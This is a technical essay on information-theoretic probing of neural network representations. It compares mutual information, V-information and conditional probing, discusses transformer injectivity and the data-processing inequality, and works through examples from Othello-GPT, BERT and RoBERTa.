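For world models of Othello, the theorem implies that any one-to-one encoding of the moves has the same mutual information with the board as the moves themselves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that the moves S and the rules determine the board B, so H(B | S) = 0 and I(B; S) = H(B), the maximum possible.

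An ideal probe could therefore read the board without error from Othello-GPT, from the same network with random weights, or from an encrypted list of moves, by undoing the encoding and then replaying the game. Li and colleagues point out that a program for replaying games is easy to write. An ideal probe's success would therefore be no evidence of a world model, which is the extreme case of Mitchell's worry about powerful probes.

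Even an ideal probe would fail at one place, the start of the residual stream. Researchers usually probe the vector at a single position, and the theorem applies to that vector only if it distinguishes every possible history. The starting vectors don't, because in the standard design, which *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) defines formally, each is the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the position. The third starting vector in an Othello game thus depends only on the third move.

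The games f5, f6, e6 and d3, c3, e6 are both legal, and both have the same starting vector at the third position. Black has a disc on f5 in the first game, but f5 is empty in the second, so no probe of that vector can distinguish the two boards.

The first attention step brings in information from the earlier positions, so the third vectors can differ after it. Mutual information at a single position can therefore rise from one layer to the next. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the new vector is a function of all the starting vectors, which contained the complete list of moves.

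### Eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tried their method on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. One task was to label each word's part of speech, and the other was to label the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. The second task needs more context. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" but the object in "greed can blind love".

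They compared BERT with fastText, which gives every word one fixed vector regardless of its sentence. If c is the function that strips away the context, the gain from context is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

which the data-processing inequality forbids from being negative. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with varying numbers of layers and other settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. Some of the results, in bits:

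| Task and language | Entropy of the labels | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Relation, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Relation, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

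BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. It did better on grammatical relations in all eleven, but by no more than about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors encode little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

That reading seems a little harsh, because the percentages are shares of the labels' total entropy, and any word list would remove most of that entropy. In English, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty about grammatical relations, and BERT cut this by more than half, to 0.45 bits.

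The six negative gains for parts of speech are more instructive. Each estimate is a difference between two cross-entropies, and each cross-entropy includes its own KL term:

estimated gain = G + KL for fastText − KL for BERT

In Turkish, the estimated gain is −0.13 bits, but the true gain is at least zero, so the BERT probe must have fallen short of the true probabilities by at least 0.13 bits more than the fastText probe did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) gives the same explanation for negative gains in its own comparisons, where a probe with more inputs can score worse because it is harder to fit.

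Pimentel and colleagues also tested "one-hot" codes, which in effect give each word an arbitrary serial number. In theory these contain the same information as fastText vectors, since both identify the word. But in Turkish the probes left 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with one-hot codes and only 0.23 with fastText. A probe can learn from fastText vectors that similar words tend to behave alike, but it can't infer anything from the one-hot code of a word missing from its training data. Even the best result from 50 probes evidently depended on the form of the information as well as its amount.

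### Opposite lessons from one theorem

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from these results. Pimentel and colleagues advise using the strongest probe available. They say future work should study how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there is, but they do not try to define ease of extraction. They also warn that the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of ease, because a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any reasonable function.

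Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem and conclude that mutual information was the wrong quantity to estimate. Suppose someone gives every possible sentence its own whole number. The number identifies the sentence, so it has the same mutual information with any linguistic property as BERT's vectors do. But knowing that "love" is a noun in sentence 4,017 doesn't help identify its part of speech in sentence 4,018. Similarly, an encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the readable text, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much work it takes to extract the information, even if that work includes breaking the code. Hewitt and colleagues hold that a good representation makes information easier to extract, and that a probe should measure this effect, which they do using V-information.

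The sentence-numbering example is hard to answer, because anyone who says that probes should estimate mutual information has to accept that a list of serial numbers represents syntax as fully as any language model. Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped prove the original theorem, have since moved closer to Hewitt's view. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they agree that the value an ideal probe would find gives little information about the representations. They propose measuring how much a reader can extract after seeing a limited number of examples.

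Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. They rearrange the equation for the bound as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

and argue that a low loss can have two causes. Either the activations are rich in information, or the probe has learned the task well and its KL term is small.

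The equation is correct, and because its KL term cannot be negative, a low loss always requires high mutual information, however powerful the probe is. But if one network gives a lower loss than another, the equation alone can't show whether the difference comes from the mutual information or from how well the probe fits. It also can't show whether the network or the probe did the computation. For a perfect probe on either R1 or R2, the mutual information is 1 bit and the KL term is zero, although only the probe on R1 has to compare the bits.

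A different remedy comes from neuroscience. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding that a network has computed something because a powerful decoder can find it. They studied small networks that earlier researchers had credited with representing probabilities. One network combined two noisy cues to estimate a stimulus, and its hidden layer could then be reused without retraining in a larger network that handled a third cue. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that the larger network would do just as well with a "copycat" layer that only passes the two cues along.

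They therefore require the hidden layer to be minimal as well as sufficient. The target must be readable from it, and input details that don't matter to the target must be gone. They trained one set of probes to recover the correct probabilities and another to recover the raw input. The networks failed this test because their hidden layers had mostly recoded the input instead of reducing it to the probabilities.

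Minimality is good evidence of computation, since a copy of the input isn't minimal, but it is too strict as a requirement. R2 contains both input bits, yet a network that received only a and b must have computed the product. Kalburge and Lengyel define a weaker category for such cases, in which a linear readout can recover the target while the rest of the input remains elsewhere in the vector. If transformers keep all the information in their input, as the theorem assumes, they would rarely fit a stronger category.

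### Are transformers one-to-one?

Pimentel and colleagues supported their assumption by observing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. This is suggestive but isn't a proof, because a function can map two inputs to the same output even when many other outputs are available. Some parts of a transformer do this. Layer normalisation, for example, gives the same output for a vector and for a copy with the same constant added to every entry.

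*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer is not one-to-one on arbitrary vectors but may still be one-to-one on the much smaller set of vectors that come from actual text. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token from the tokens before it, are one-to-one on this smaller set. The proof does not cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only transformer.

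Their result is that, with probability one, any two different inputs give different vectors at the last position of the final layer. The result holds if the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite and the network's functions are real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them near every point. The initial weights must also come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1.

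In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two inputs and consider which weights would give them the same vector. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the vectors differ.

In a toy version with a single weight θ, one input produces θ and another produces θ². These outputs are equal only when θ is 0 or 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value. Because there are finitely many inputs, and so finitely many pairs, the probability that any pair coincides is also zero. A gradient descent step cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume, so training preserves this result.

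The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not real-analytic. In the toy version, ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ) are both zero for every negative θ, which may be half of the possible weights. Many language models instead use smoother functions, such as GELU, which the theorem covers.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the analysis to every layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of inputs coincides whatever the weights are, or almost all weights keep every pair apart. The starting vector at a single Othello position is a case of the first kind.

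Nikolaou and colleagues also tested whether different texts produce the same vector in real models. They took 100,000 texts, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position vectors in each of several models, and found no matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches.

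They then recovered the text itself. Their algorithm, SIPIT, works from left to right. At each position, it runs the network on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose activations match. On 100 inputs of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in an average of 28 seconds.

SIPIT needs a complete copy of the network and the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. A probe usually has only one vector and no copy of the network.

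The theorem holds before training as well as after it, so a network doesn't need training to be one-to-one or to have the full mutual information with the board.

### Rounding and noise

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a vector can take only finitely many values. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, derive a simple limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can distinguish at most 2^(db) inputs, so the number of arbitrary tokens it can store is at most

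d × b ÷ log₂(vocabulary size).

A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can distinguish all sequences of up to about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. For longer inputs, some sequences must share a vector. The theorem avoids this limit only because it treats activations as exact real numbers. The limit doesn't matter for Othello, where a full game is at most 60 moves on 60 squares and takes about 354 bits to encode. Othello-GPT's residual stream has 512 numbers at each position, so even one bit per number would be enough.

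Capacity is only an upper limit, and different inputs may still produce the same activations in practice. Von Strauss ran models at 16-bit precision and rounded the activations. Rounding to 8 bits produced no coincidences, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 coinciding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The one-to-one assumption therefore looks safe for ordinary inputs at ordinary precision.

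Noise is more of a problem. Von Strauss proves that a set of vectors is certain to stay distinct if no vector moves by more than half the smallest distance between any two. At Llama's first layer, that limit is only 0.0005. With larger disturbances, a reader may confuse some inputs, and then mutual information can depend on how the network has arranged the vectors.

In the parity example, suppose that each number in the activation vector independently has a 10% chance of flipping sign after the network computes it. To get y from the noisy R1, a reader multiplies the two bits, and the product is wrong if exactly one of them has flipped, which happens 18% of the time. The mutual information between R1 and y therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.32. The third number in R2 is wrong only 10% of the time, so by itself it has 0.53 bits of information about y. With noise, the explicit encoding contains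 more information about y than the implicit one.

The data-processing inequality still holds, because the network computed the product before the noise was added, and nobody could reconstruct the noisy R2 from the noisy R1. Brains are noisy, so measuring mutual information may well help us learn how a brain area encodes a variable. An artificial network normally has no such noise when it runs, apart from rounding.

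### The ideal probe and the trained probe

The remaining premise is that the probe is ideal, and a real probe can be far from ideal. Li and colleagues' untrained network should preserve the list of moves about as well as the trained network does, so an ideal probe would have made almost no errors on it. A probe with one hidden layer got about a quarter of the squares wrong.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured the effect of the amount of training data by training linear and nonlinear probes on samples ranging from a single example to a whole annotated corpus, in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish. Fixed random vectors for words in theory contain the same information about parts of speech as fastText vectors, but the probes extracted much less from them at first and approached the fastText results only slowly as the data grew. On grammatical relations with very little data, probes using vectors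 from BERT and similar models made worse predictions than the overall frequency of each label would give. These probes had so many numbers to work with that they overfitted the few examples.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests how well a decoder can reconstruct a network's input. It presents its results as relative to the decoder and does not claim to have estimated mutual information.

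### When the objection is correct

Critics of nonlinear probes sometimes say that they only measure mutual information. This is true of an ideal probe on a typical transformer. H(T) minus a probe's cross-entropy equals I(T; R) only if the KL term in the equation for the bound is zero, so the probe must be able to express the true probabilities, and its training must find them. If the activations are also one-to-one with the input and free of noise, the result equals I(T; S). It is then the same at every layer that meets these conditions, and the same before and after the network is trained, so it reveals nothing about what the network has done.

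Estimates of mutual information from a small probe with limited data are mostly wrong. As an invented example, suppose the colour of a square has an entropy of 1.4 bits. A probe with one hidden layer leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the colour when it reads a trained network and 0.9 bits when it reads an untrained one. The mutual information is therefore between 1.3 and 1.4 bits for the trained network, and between 0.5 and 1.4 bits for the untrained one. If both networks are one-to-one, the true value is 1.4 bits for both.

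The probe's score on the trained network is therefore close to the mutual information, but it also shows that a probe of that size can extract the colour, which mutual information alone would not guarantee. Both networks have the same mutual information with the colour, so the 0.8-bit difference between the two scores must come from how the networks arrange that information and how much of the remaining computation a probe of that size can learn to do.

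## Usable information and V-information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue that information is always relative to a reader, and that every real reader has limits. They therefore treat the gap between a probe's score and the true mutual information as part of what they measure, whereas someone estimating mutual information would treat it as an error. Similarly, cryptographers ask what an adversary with limited computation could learn, because one with unlimited computation could break most practical ciphers.

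### The definitions

Let T be the target variable, R the activation vector and ∅ a blank input. A prediction rule f takes either a vector r or the blank and returns a probability for each possible value of T. Here f[r](t) is the probability that f assigns to t given the input r.

A predictive family V is the set of rules that a reader may use. It must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If some rule in V can return the probabilities P, V must also contain a rule that returns P for every vector and for the blank. The reader can therefore always ignore the activations. Linear probes meet the condition because setting all the weights to zero leaves only the constants.

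The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that rules in V can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](T)], over all f in V

E is the average over cases. The infimum, inf, is a value that the losses can approach as closely as one likes, even if no single rule reaches it. The V-entropy is the same quantity for a reader who gets only the blank:

H_V(T) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](T)], over all f in V

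V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Without optional ignorance, this difference could be negative. In the two-bit example, where y = ab, suppose V contained only one rule, which assigns probability 0.9 to y = a when given the input and 0.5 to each value of y when the input is blank. Since y equals a half the time, the average loss would be 1.74 bits with the input and 1 bit without it, so the V-information would be −0.74 bits. Optional ignorance requires V to include a rule that assigns 0.5 to each value of y whatever the input, which raises the V-information to zero.

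Enlarging the family can lower both entropies but never raise them. V-information is the difference between the two, so a larger family doesn't always have more of it. It does for the probes in this dispute, because a softmax with free constants can match the overall frequencies of the answers. H_V(T) therefore equals the ordinary entropy H(T) with or without a hidden layer.

### Mutual information and explained variance

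If V contains every possible rule, V-information is mutual information. The average loss of any rule f is

H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ f),

where the KL term is again the extra loss from using f instead of the true probabilities p. An unrestricted family includes the true probabilities, so the smallest possible KL term is zero and H_V(T | R) = H(T | R). For a restricted family with H_V(T) = H(T), the result is

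I_V(R → T) = I(T; R) − inf KL(p ‖ f), over all f in V.

A researcher who trains a probe to put a lower bound on mutual information also estimates V-information for that kind of probe. Pimentel and colleagues could run the same experiment as their critics and get the same number, but the two sides would disagree about whether the KL term, which is the gap between the bound and the mutual information, is a defect of the probe or a property of the encoding.

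The KL term of a trained probe combines the loss caused by restricting the probe family with the loss that better training could remove. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026), which concerns communication between AI systems, separates the two and calls the first the "family gap". A linear probe on R1 = (a, b) has a family gap of 1 bit. A probe with two hidden units that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a KL term of 0.15 bits, but its family gap is zero because further training could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

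Another special case is ordinary linear regression. Suppose T is a number, and each rule in V answers with a bell curve of variance ½ whose centre m is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The height of the curve at t is e^(−(t − m)²)/√π, so with natural logarithms the loss is

(t − m)² + ½ ln π.

With a blank input, the best m is the mean of T, and the average squared error is the variance of T. With the activations, the best m is the least-squares prediction, and the average squared error is the residual variance. The constant cancels, so

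I_V(R → T) = Var(T) − residual variance = Var(T) × share of variance explained.

Statisticians write that share as R², which is unrelated to the activation vector R. If T has a variance of 4 and the regression leaves a variance of 1 unexplained, the share is 0.75 and the V-information is 3 nats (one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). The share is easier to compare across targets, because recording T in units half as large would quadruple the V-information but leave the share unchanged. Researchers who report the R² of a linear regression probe are reporting its V-information divided by the variance of T.

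### Encrypted messages

Xu and colleagues also give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Encryption leaves the text's mutual information with its topic unchanged. But for a realistic family of language-processing rules, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic, while the plain text may have a great deal. Decryption therefore creates V-information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into French and can no longer use the English sentences once they are encrypted.

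The two-bit example is a cipher in which y is the message, b is the key, and a = yb is the encrypted message. Multiplying a by the key recovers the message, since ab = yb² = y. R1 therefore contains both the encrypted message and its key, and a network that computes their product decrypts the message.

The same difference can arise without secrecy. Xu and colleagues made videos of handwritten digits that move by fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't show which frames are close together in time. When they used an image-prediction network as the family, V-information was generally higher for frames closer together, and they could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. Long lists of Othello moves are presumably similar, since working out the board means simulating every move.

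### Why the data-processing inequality survives

Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating the data-processing inequality, as do Frey and Ethayarajh. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) say in *Data Checklist* that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. Their description is better because the inequality applies to mutual information, not V-information, and it holds in every example above.

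Without the key b, for instance, the encrypted bit a has no mutual information with the message y, so no processing of a can reveal anything about y. Decryption can only help a reader who already has enough information to determine the message.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) extends the inequality from logarithmic loss to other losses, as long as the reader may use any decision rule. One step of the proof can fail for a limited reader. Suppose some rule g predicts T well from t(R), a function of R. A reader who has R can do at least as well by computing t(R) and then applying g, but only if this combined rule is in the family of rules the reader may use. An unrestricted family always contains it, but a restricted one may not. If t is decryption, for example, the combined rule would have to break the cipher.

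If t is a matrix multiplication, then t followed by a linear probe is another linear probe, so the inequality also holds for linear V-information. Rotating, rescaling or mixing the activations with fixed weights therefore can never make a variable more linearly readable. When linear V-information at one position rises from one layer to the next, the cause must be a nonlinear step or information that attention has brought from other positions.

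### Parity in bits

Let V be logistic regression, which is a linear probe with a softmax for two possible answers. From R1 it computes a score s = ua + vb + c, and gives y = +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss on each case is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where m = ys is the margin, positive when the score has the right sign. The margins in the four cases are

u + v + c, −u − v + c, −u + v − c and u − v − c.

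These margins add up to zero whatever the weights are. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Setting every weight to zero gives a loss of exactly 1 bit. The best predictor therefore assigns each label probability 1/2, and I_V(R1 → y) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Given R2 = (a, b, ab), logistic regression can put a weight w on the third number and zero on the others, which makes every margin w. The loss is 0.45 bits at w = 1, 0.07 at w = 3, and 0.01 at w = 5. The loss approaches zero as w grows but never reaches it, so the V-information is 1 bit in the limit.

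R1 scores 0 bits even though a linear boundary can classify three of the four cases correctly. The boundary's score, a + b − 1, gives margins of 1, 1, 1 and −3. The misclassified case is three times as far from the boundary as the others, so the probe is most confident where it is wrong. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin flip. Shrinking all the weights to a tenth of their size lowers the loss to 1.005 bits, which is still worse than a coin flip.

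The result also depends on which linear family we choose. Suppose a reader compares the weighted sum with a threshold and can then pick any probabilities for each side. The same boundary puts (+1, +1) on one side, where y is certainly +1. The remaining three cases are on the other side, where y is −1 two times out of three and the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. The average loss is ¾ × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so this reader gets 0.31 bits from R1. Both readers use a flat boundary and differ only in how they turn the score into probabilities.

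A probe with two hidden units can compute the product from R1 or R2 and multiply it by a large weight, so it gets about 1 bit from either.

| Predictive family | V-information from R1 | V-information from R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0 bits | approaches 1 bit |
| Threshold with free probabilities | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| One hidden layer, at least two units | approaches 1 bit | approaches 1 bit |
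| All functions (mutual information) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

So whether R1 and R2 are equivalent depends on the reader. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) generalize this idea in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, where they call two encodings functionally similar under V if neither adds V-information about the target once the reader has the other. R1 and R2 are not similar for logistic regression, because R2 adds 1 bit to R1, but they are similar for probes with a hidden layer, because neither adds anything to the other.

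### Estimating V-information from samples

A researcher has only a sample of N cases, so the true averages in the definitions are out of reach. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error that results from using sample averages instead. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

4 Rad_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

Rad_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely its log-probabilities can match N random plus and minus signs. A family that can match random signs well can also fit chance patterns in the sample. For simple families, Rad_N typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the data halves the bound on the error.

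If V contains all functions and no two activation vectors are the same, V contains a rule to fit any pattern of signs, however large the sample, so Rad_N never shrinks and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. This fits the well-known difficulty of estimating mutual information for long vectors of continuous numbers. Even logistic regression needs a cap on its weights to satisfy the condition on B. In the parity example, capping w at 5 loses only 0.01 bits.

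The guarantee can be loose. Xu and colleagues work out a case of linear regression in which the inputs and targets have length at most 1. With their bounds and 10,000 samples, the theorem allows an error of about 0.40 nats at 90% confidence, although the V-information here can't exceed 0.5 nats. A million samples reduce the possible error to 0.04 nats. Estimates can be useful even when the guarantee is loose. In one of their simulations, a method based on V-information recovered the correct tree of dependencies among a set of variables from only about 100 samples.

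In practice, researchers train one model with the input and one without it, then compare their losses on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues note that an estimate may be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero, so they ignore anything smaller than 0.01 bits. Frey and Ethayarajh add that for large families, such as language models, training is not guaranteed to find the best rule. Linear probes have an advantage here because fitting them is a convex problem.

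Even for linear probes, a small sample can give a misleading estimate of V-information. A one-hot code has a separate entry for each word, so a linear probe on it can give each word its own probabilities. No other encoding of the word alone can therefore have more V-information about its part of speech. Yet in Pimentel and colleagues' Turkish experiment, the probes did much worse with one-hot codes than with fastText vectors because they couldn't learn the best rule from the training data.

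Pimentel and Cotterell prove that Bayesian mutual information, their measure for a reader with limited examples, converges to V-information as the number of examples grows, under some technical conditions. V-information is therefore the limit of a learning curve, and it doesn't measure how many examples the reader needs to approach that limit.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues use V-information to ask what a layer adds to a simpler baseline. A common method is to probe the layer and the baseline separately and subtract one score from the other, which estimates

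I_V(R → T) − I_V(B → T),

where B is the baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word. This can give a negative result for a layer that contributes something new. Suppose the target consists of three independent bits, the baseline contains the first two, and the layer contains only the third. Subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, although the layer supplies the one bit that the baseline lacks.

Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional V-information instead:

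I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

To estimate it, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline joined to the layer's activations and another on the baseline joined to a string of zeros, then subtract the first probe's loss from the second's. In the three-bit example, the losses are 0 bits and 1 bit, so the estimate is 1 bit. This method requires a probe that can ignore any part of its input. They point out that a probe with a frozen, random first layer would not qualify, because that layer mixes the inputs before the probe can ignore any of them.

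They tested the method on two language models, using linear probes followed by a softmax. ELMo has a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that take in context. Earlier studies had found more information about syntax in the first context layer than in the second. Subtraction gave the same result, with the first layer adding 0.20 bits about parts of speech to the word vectors and the second adding 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the difference came from information that was already in the word vectors and had become harder to read in the second layer.

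RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, has twelve layers above its word vectors. The table compares a middle layer with the last one, in bits gained over the word vectors:

| Property | Layer 4, subtraction | Layer 12, subtraction | Layer 4, conditional | Layer 12, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
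| Named entity | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

The gain about parts of speech falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 when measured by subtraction, but barely falls when measured by conditional probing. The contribution of context is still easy to read from the last layer, and what has become harder to read is mostly what the word alone would reveal. Grammatical relations show the same pattern more weakly. The gain about sentiment peaks at layer 7, at about 0.18 bits by either method, and is much lower by the last layer.

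The sentiment figures also show roughly how large the error in these estimates is. A reader with both inputs can always ignore the word vectors, so the true conditional value can't be lower than the value from subtraction. At layer 4, however, the estimated conditional value is lower by 0.008 bits. The fall of 0.007 bits in the conditional results for parts of speech could therefore be noise.

The word vectors contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, so some of these gains at later layers come from new information reaching that position, rather than from existing information becoming easier to read.

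### Readers with limited time

Both Xu and Hewitt limit the reader by choosing the form of its rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit its running time instead. Among all the programs that finish within a set time, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P in bits + average of −log₂ P(data).

That program's average loss is the time-bounded entropy of the data, the part that still looks random to a reader with this much time. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the reader had to learn. A version for predicting one variable from another works the same way.

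These quantities can also increase through computation. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from a random one. If the seed has 128 bits and the output has a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general form of this result.

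They also used records of chess games to test how much the order of the data matters. Some transformers learned to predict the moves and then the final board, which requires only following the rules. Others received the final board first and learned to predict the moves that led to it. The total Shannon information is the same in either order. With enough computing power, the models that started from the board had higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. After further training, they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues suggest that these models had to develop a richer internal encoding of the board, but this is an inference from the models' performance.

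All readers have limited time to compute, which is a good reason to prefer V-information, which depends on the reader, to mutual information. It isn't a reason to allow linear probes but exclude probes with one hidden layer. Multiplying two bits takes a single step, so a reader under any reasonable time limit can get y from R1 as well as from R2. Similarly, a short program can get an Othello board from a list of moves by replaying the game almost instantly. Encryption is a misleading analogy for these cases because breaking a good cipher takes an impossible amount of computation.

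### Choosing the family

V-information makes the linear criterion a graded measurement instead of a pass-or-fail test. Suppose the colour of an Othello square has an entropy of 1.4 bits, a linear probe recovers 1.0 of them and a probe with a hidden layer recovers 1.3. A researcher can report that the colour is mostly linearly readable and that a hidden layer makes another 0.3 bits usable. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that, because the unit is always the bit, researchers can compare different families on the same data, or different transformations of an input for the same family. The first comparison is useful in disputes about probes and the second in studies of layers.

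The definitions apply to any family that satisfies optional ignorance, including probes with a hidden layer. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct. They treat the choice as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and say that the reasons for it must come from outside the theory. Calling R1 an implicit encoding of y because its linear V-information is zero therefore assumes that only linear readers matter.

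Xu and colleagues examined methods that train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from an adversary that tries to predict it. On three standard datasets, the methods usually worked against the type of adversary used in training, but other types, which were also neural networks, could extract more of the attribute from the same features. A score near zero for one family of predictors is therefore weak evidence about what another family could recover, even a fairly similar one.

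V-information also describes the best rule in the family, which may not be the rule any actual system uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information about the right answer for the same family, although one always answers correctly and the other is wrong half the time. In a network, the later layers determine how information in a representation affects the output. These layers have fixed weights and include nonlinear steps that no linear probe has.

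## How the network itself reads its activations

A researcher could choose a predictive family on principle by matching it to what the network's later parts can use, since that is what matters in practice. Defenders of linear probes say this criterion favours linear probes, because every part of a transformer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. Whether they are right depends on which part reads the activations and what it does after taking the weighted sums.

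### What each component can use in one step

The two-bit example is a convenient test because no linear probe can read y = ab from the bits a and b, but some transformer components can.

Before a component reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues treat this step as linear except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. That factor can carry information. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows that linear maps and normalisation together can solve the two-bit problem with no other nonlinear step. For example, suppose the stream is

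(1 + a + b, 1 − a − b, −2).

Each entry is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant, so a linear probe on this stream fails just as it does on the bits. The entries always add up to zero, so normalisation only divides them by their standard deviation, which is 1.41 when the bits differ and 2.16 when they agree. The last entry becomes −1.41 or −0.93 respectively, and a threshold between those values gives y. A linear probe can therefore fail just before normalisation and succeed just after it. The effect is probably small in practice. In a stream of 512 numbers, if the other 509 had an average of zero and an average square of 1, the divisor would differ by less than 1% between the two cases.

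Attention has a more important nonlinearity. Each attention head gives every pair of positions a score,

score(i, j) = (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the activation vectors at the two positions, and K and Q are the head's key and query matrices. A softmax then turns the scores into weights that decide how much position j takes from each position i. Since the score multiplies one weighted sum by another, it can contain the product of two activations. If one position has a and another has b, a head can give the pair a score of 3ab, which is high exactly when the bits match.

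A head can do the same with two bits, a and b, at one position, because a position can attend to itself. Suppose each bit is 1 or −1, the position's score with itself is 3ab, and the only other position it can attend to is an earlier one with a score of 0. Its attention weight on itself is then 0.95 when the bits agree and 0.05 when they differ. If the head copies a 1 from this position and a 0 from the earlier one, its output is almost exactly the information that a linear probe could not find.

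An attention head's weights determine which positions it copies from. With those weights held fixed, its output depends linearly on the activations. The head multiplies the vector at each position by a value matrix, averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies by an output matrix. These steps can move a and b to another position but cannot multiply them together. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger residual stream, so a variable that already lies along one direction is easier to move than the inputs needed to compute it. Saurez and colleagues' theorem about linear structure relies on this linear copying and on the unembedding matrix, and they concede that it may not hold for features used only in the attention scores.

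In the MLP, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the activations and then applies a function such as ReLU. A ReLU unit's output never falls as its weighted sum rises, so any threshold on the output is a flat boundary in activation space. One unit therefore can't separate the two cases better than a linear probe can, but two units together can compute y exactly.

| Component | What it does to the stream | Can it get y from a and b? |
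|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Divides by the spread of the entries | Yes, with a suitable arrangement and a threshold |
| Attention scores | Multiply two weighted sums | Yes |
| Attention values | Take weighted sums | No |
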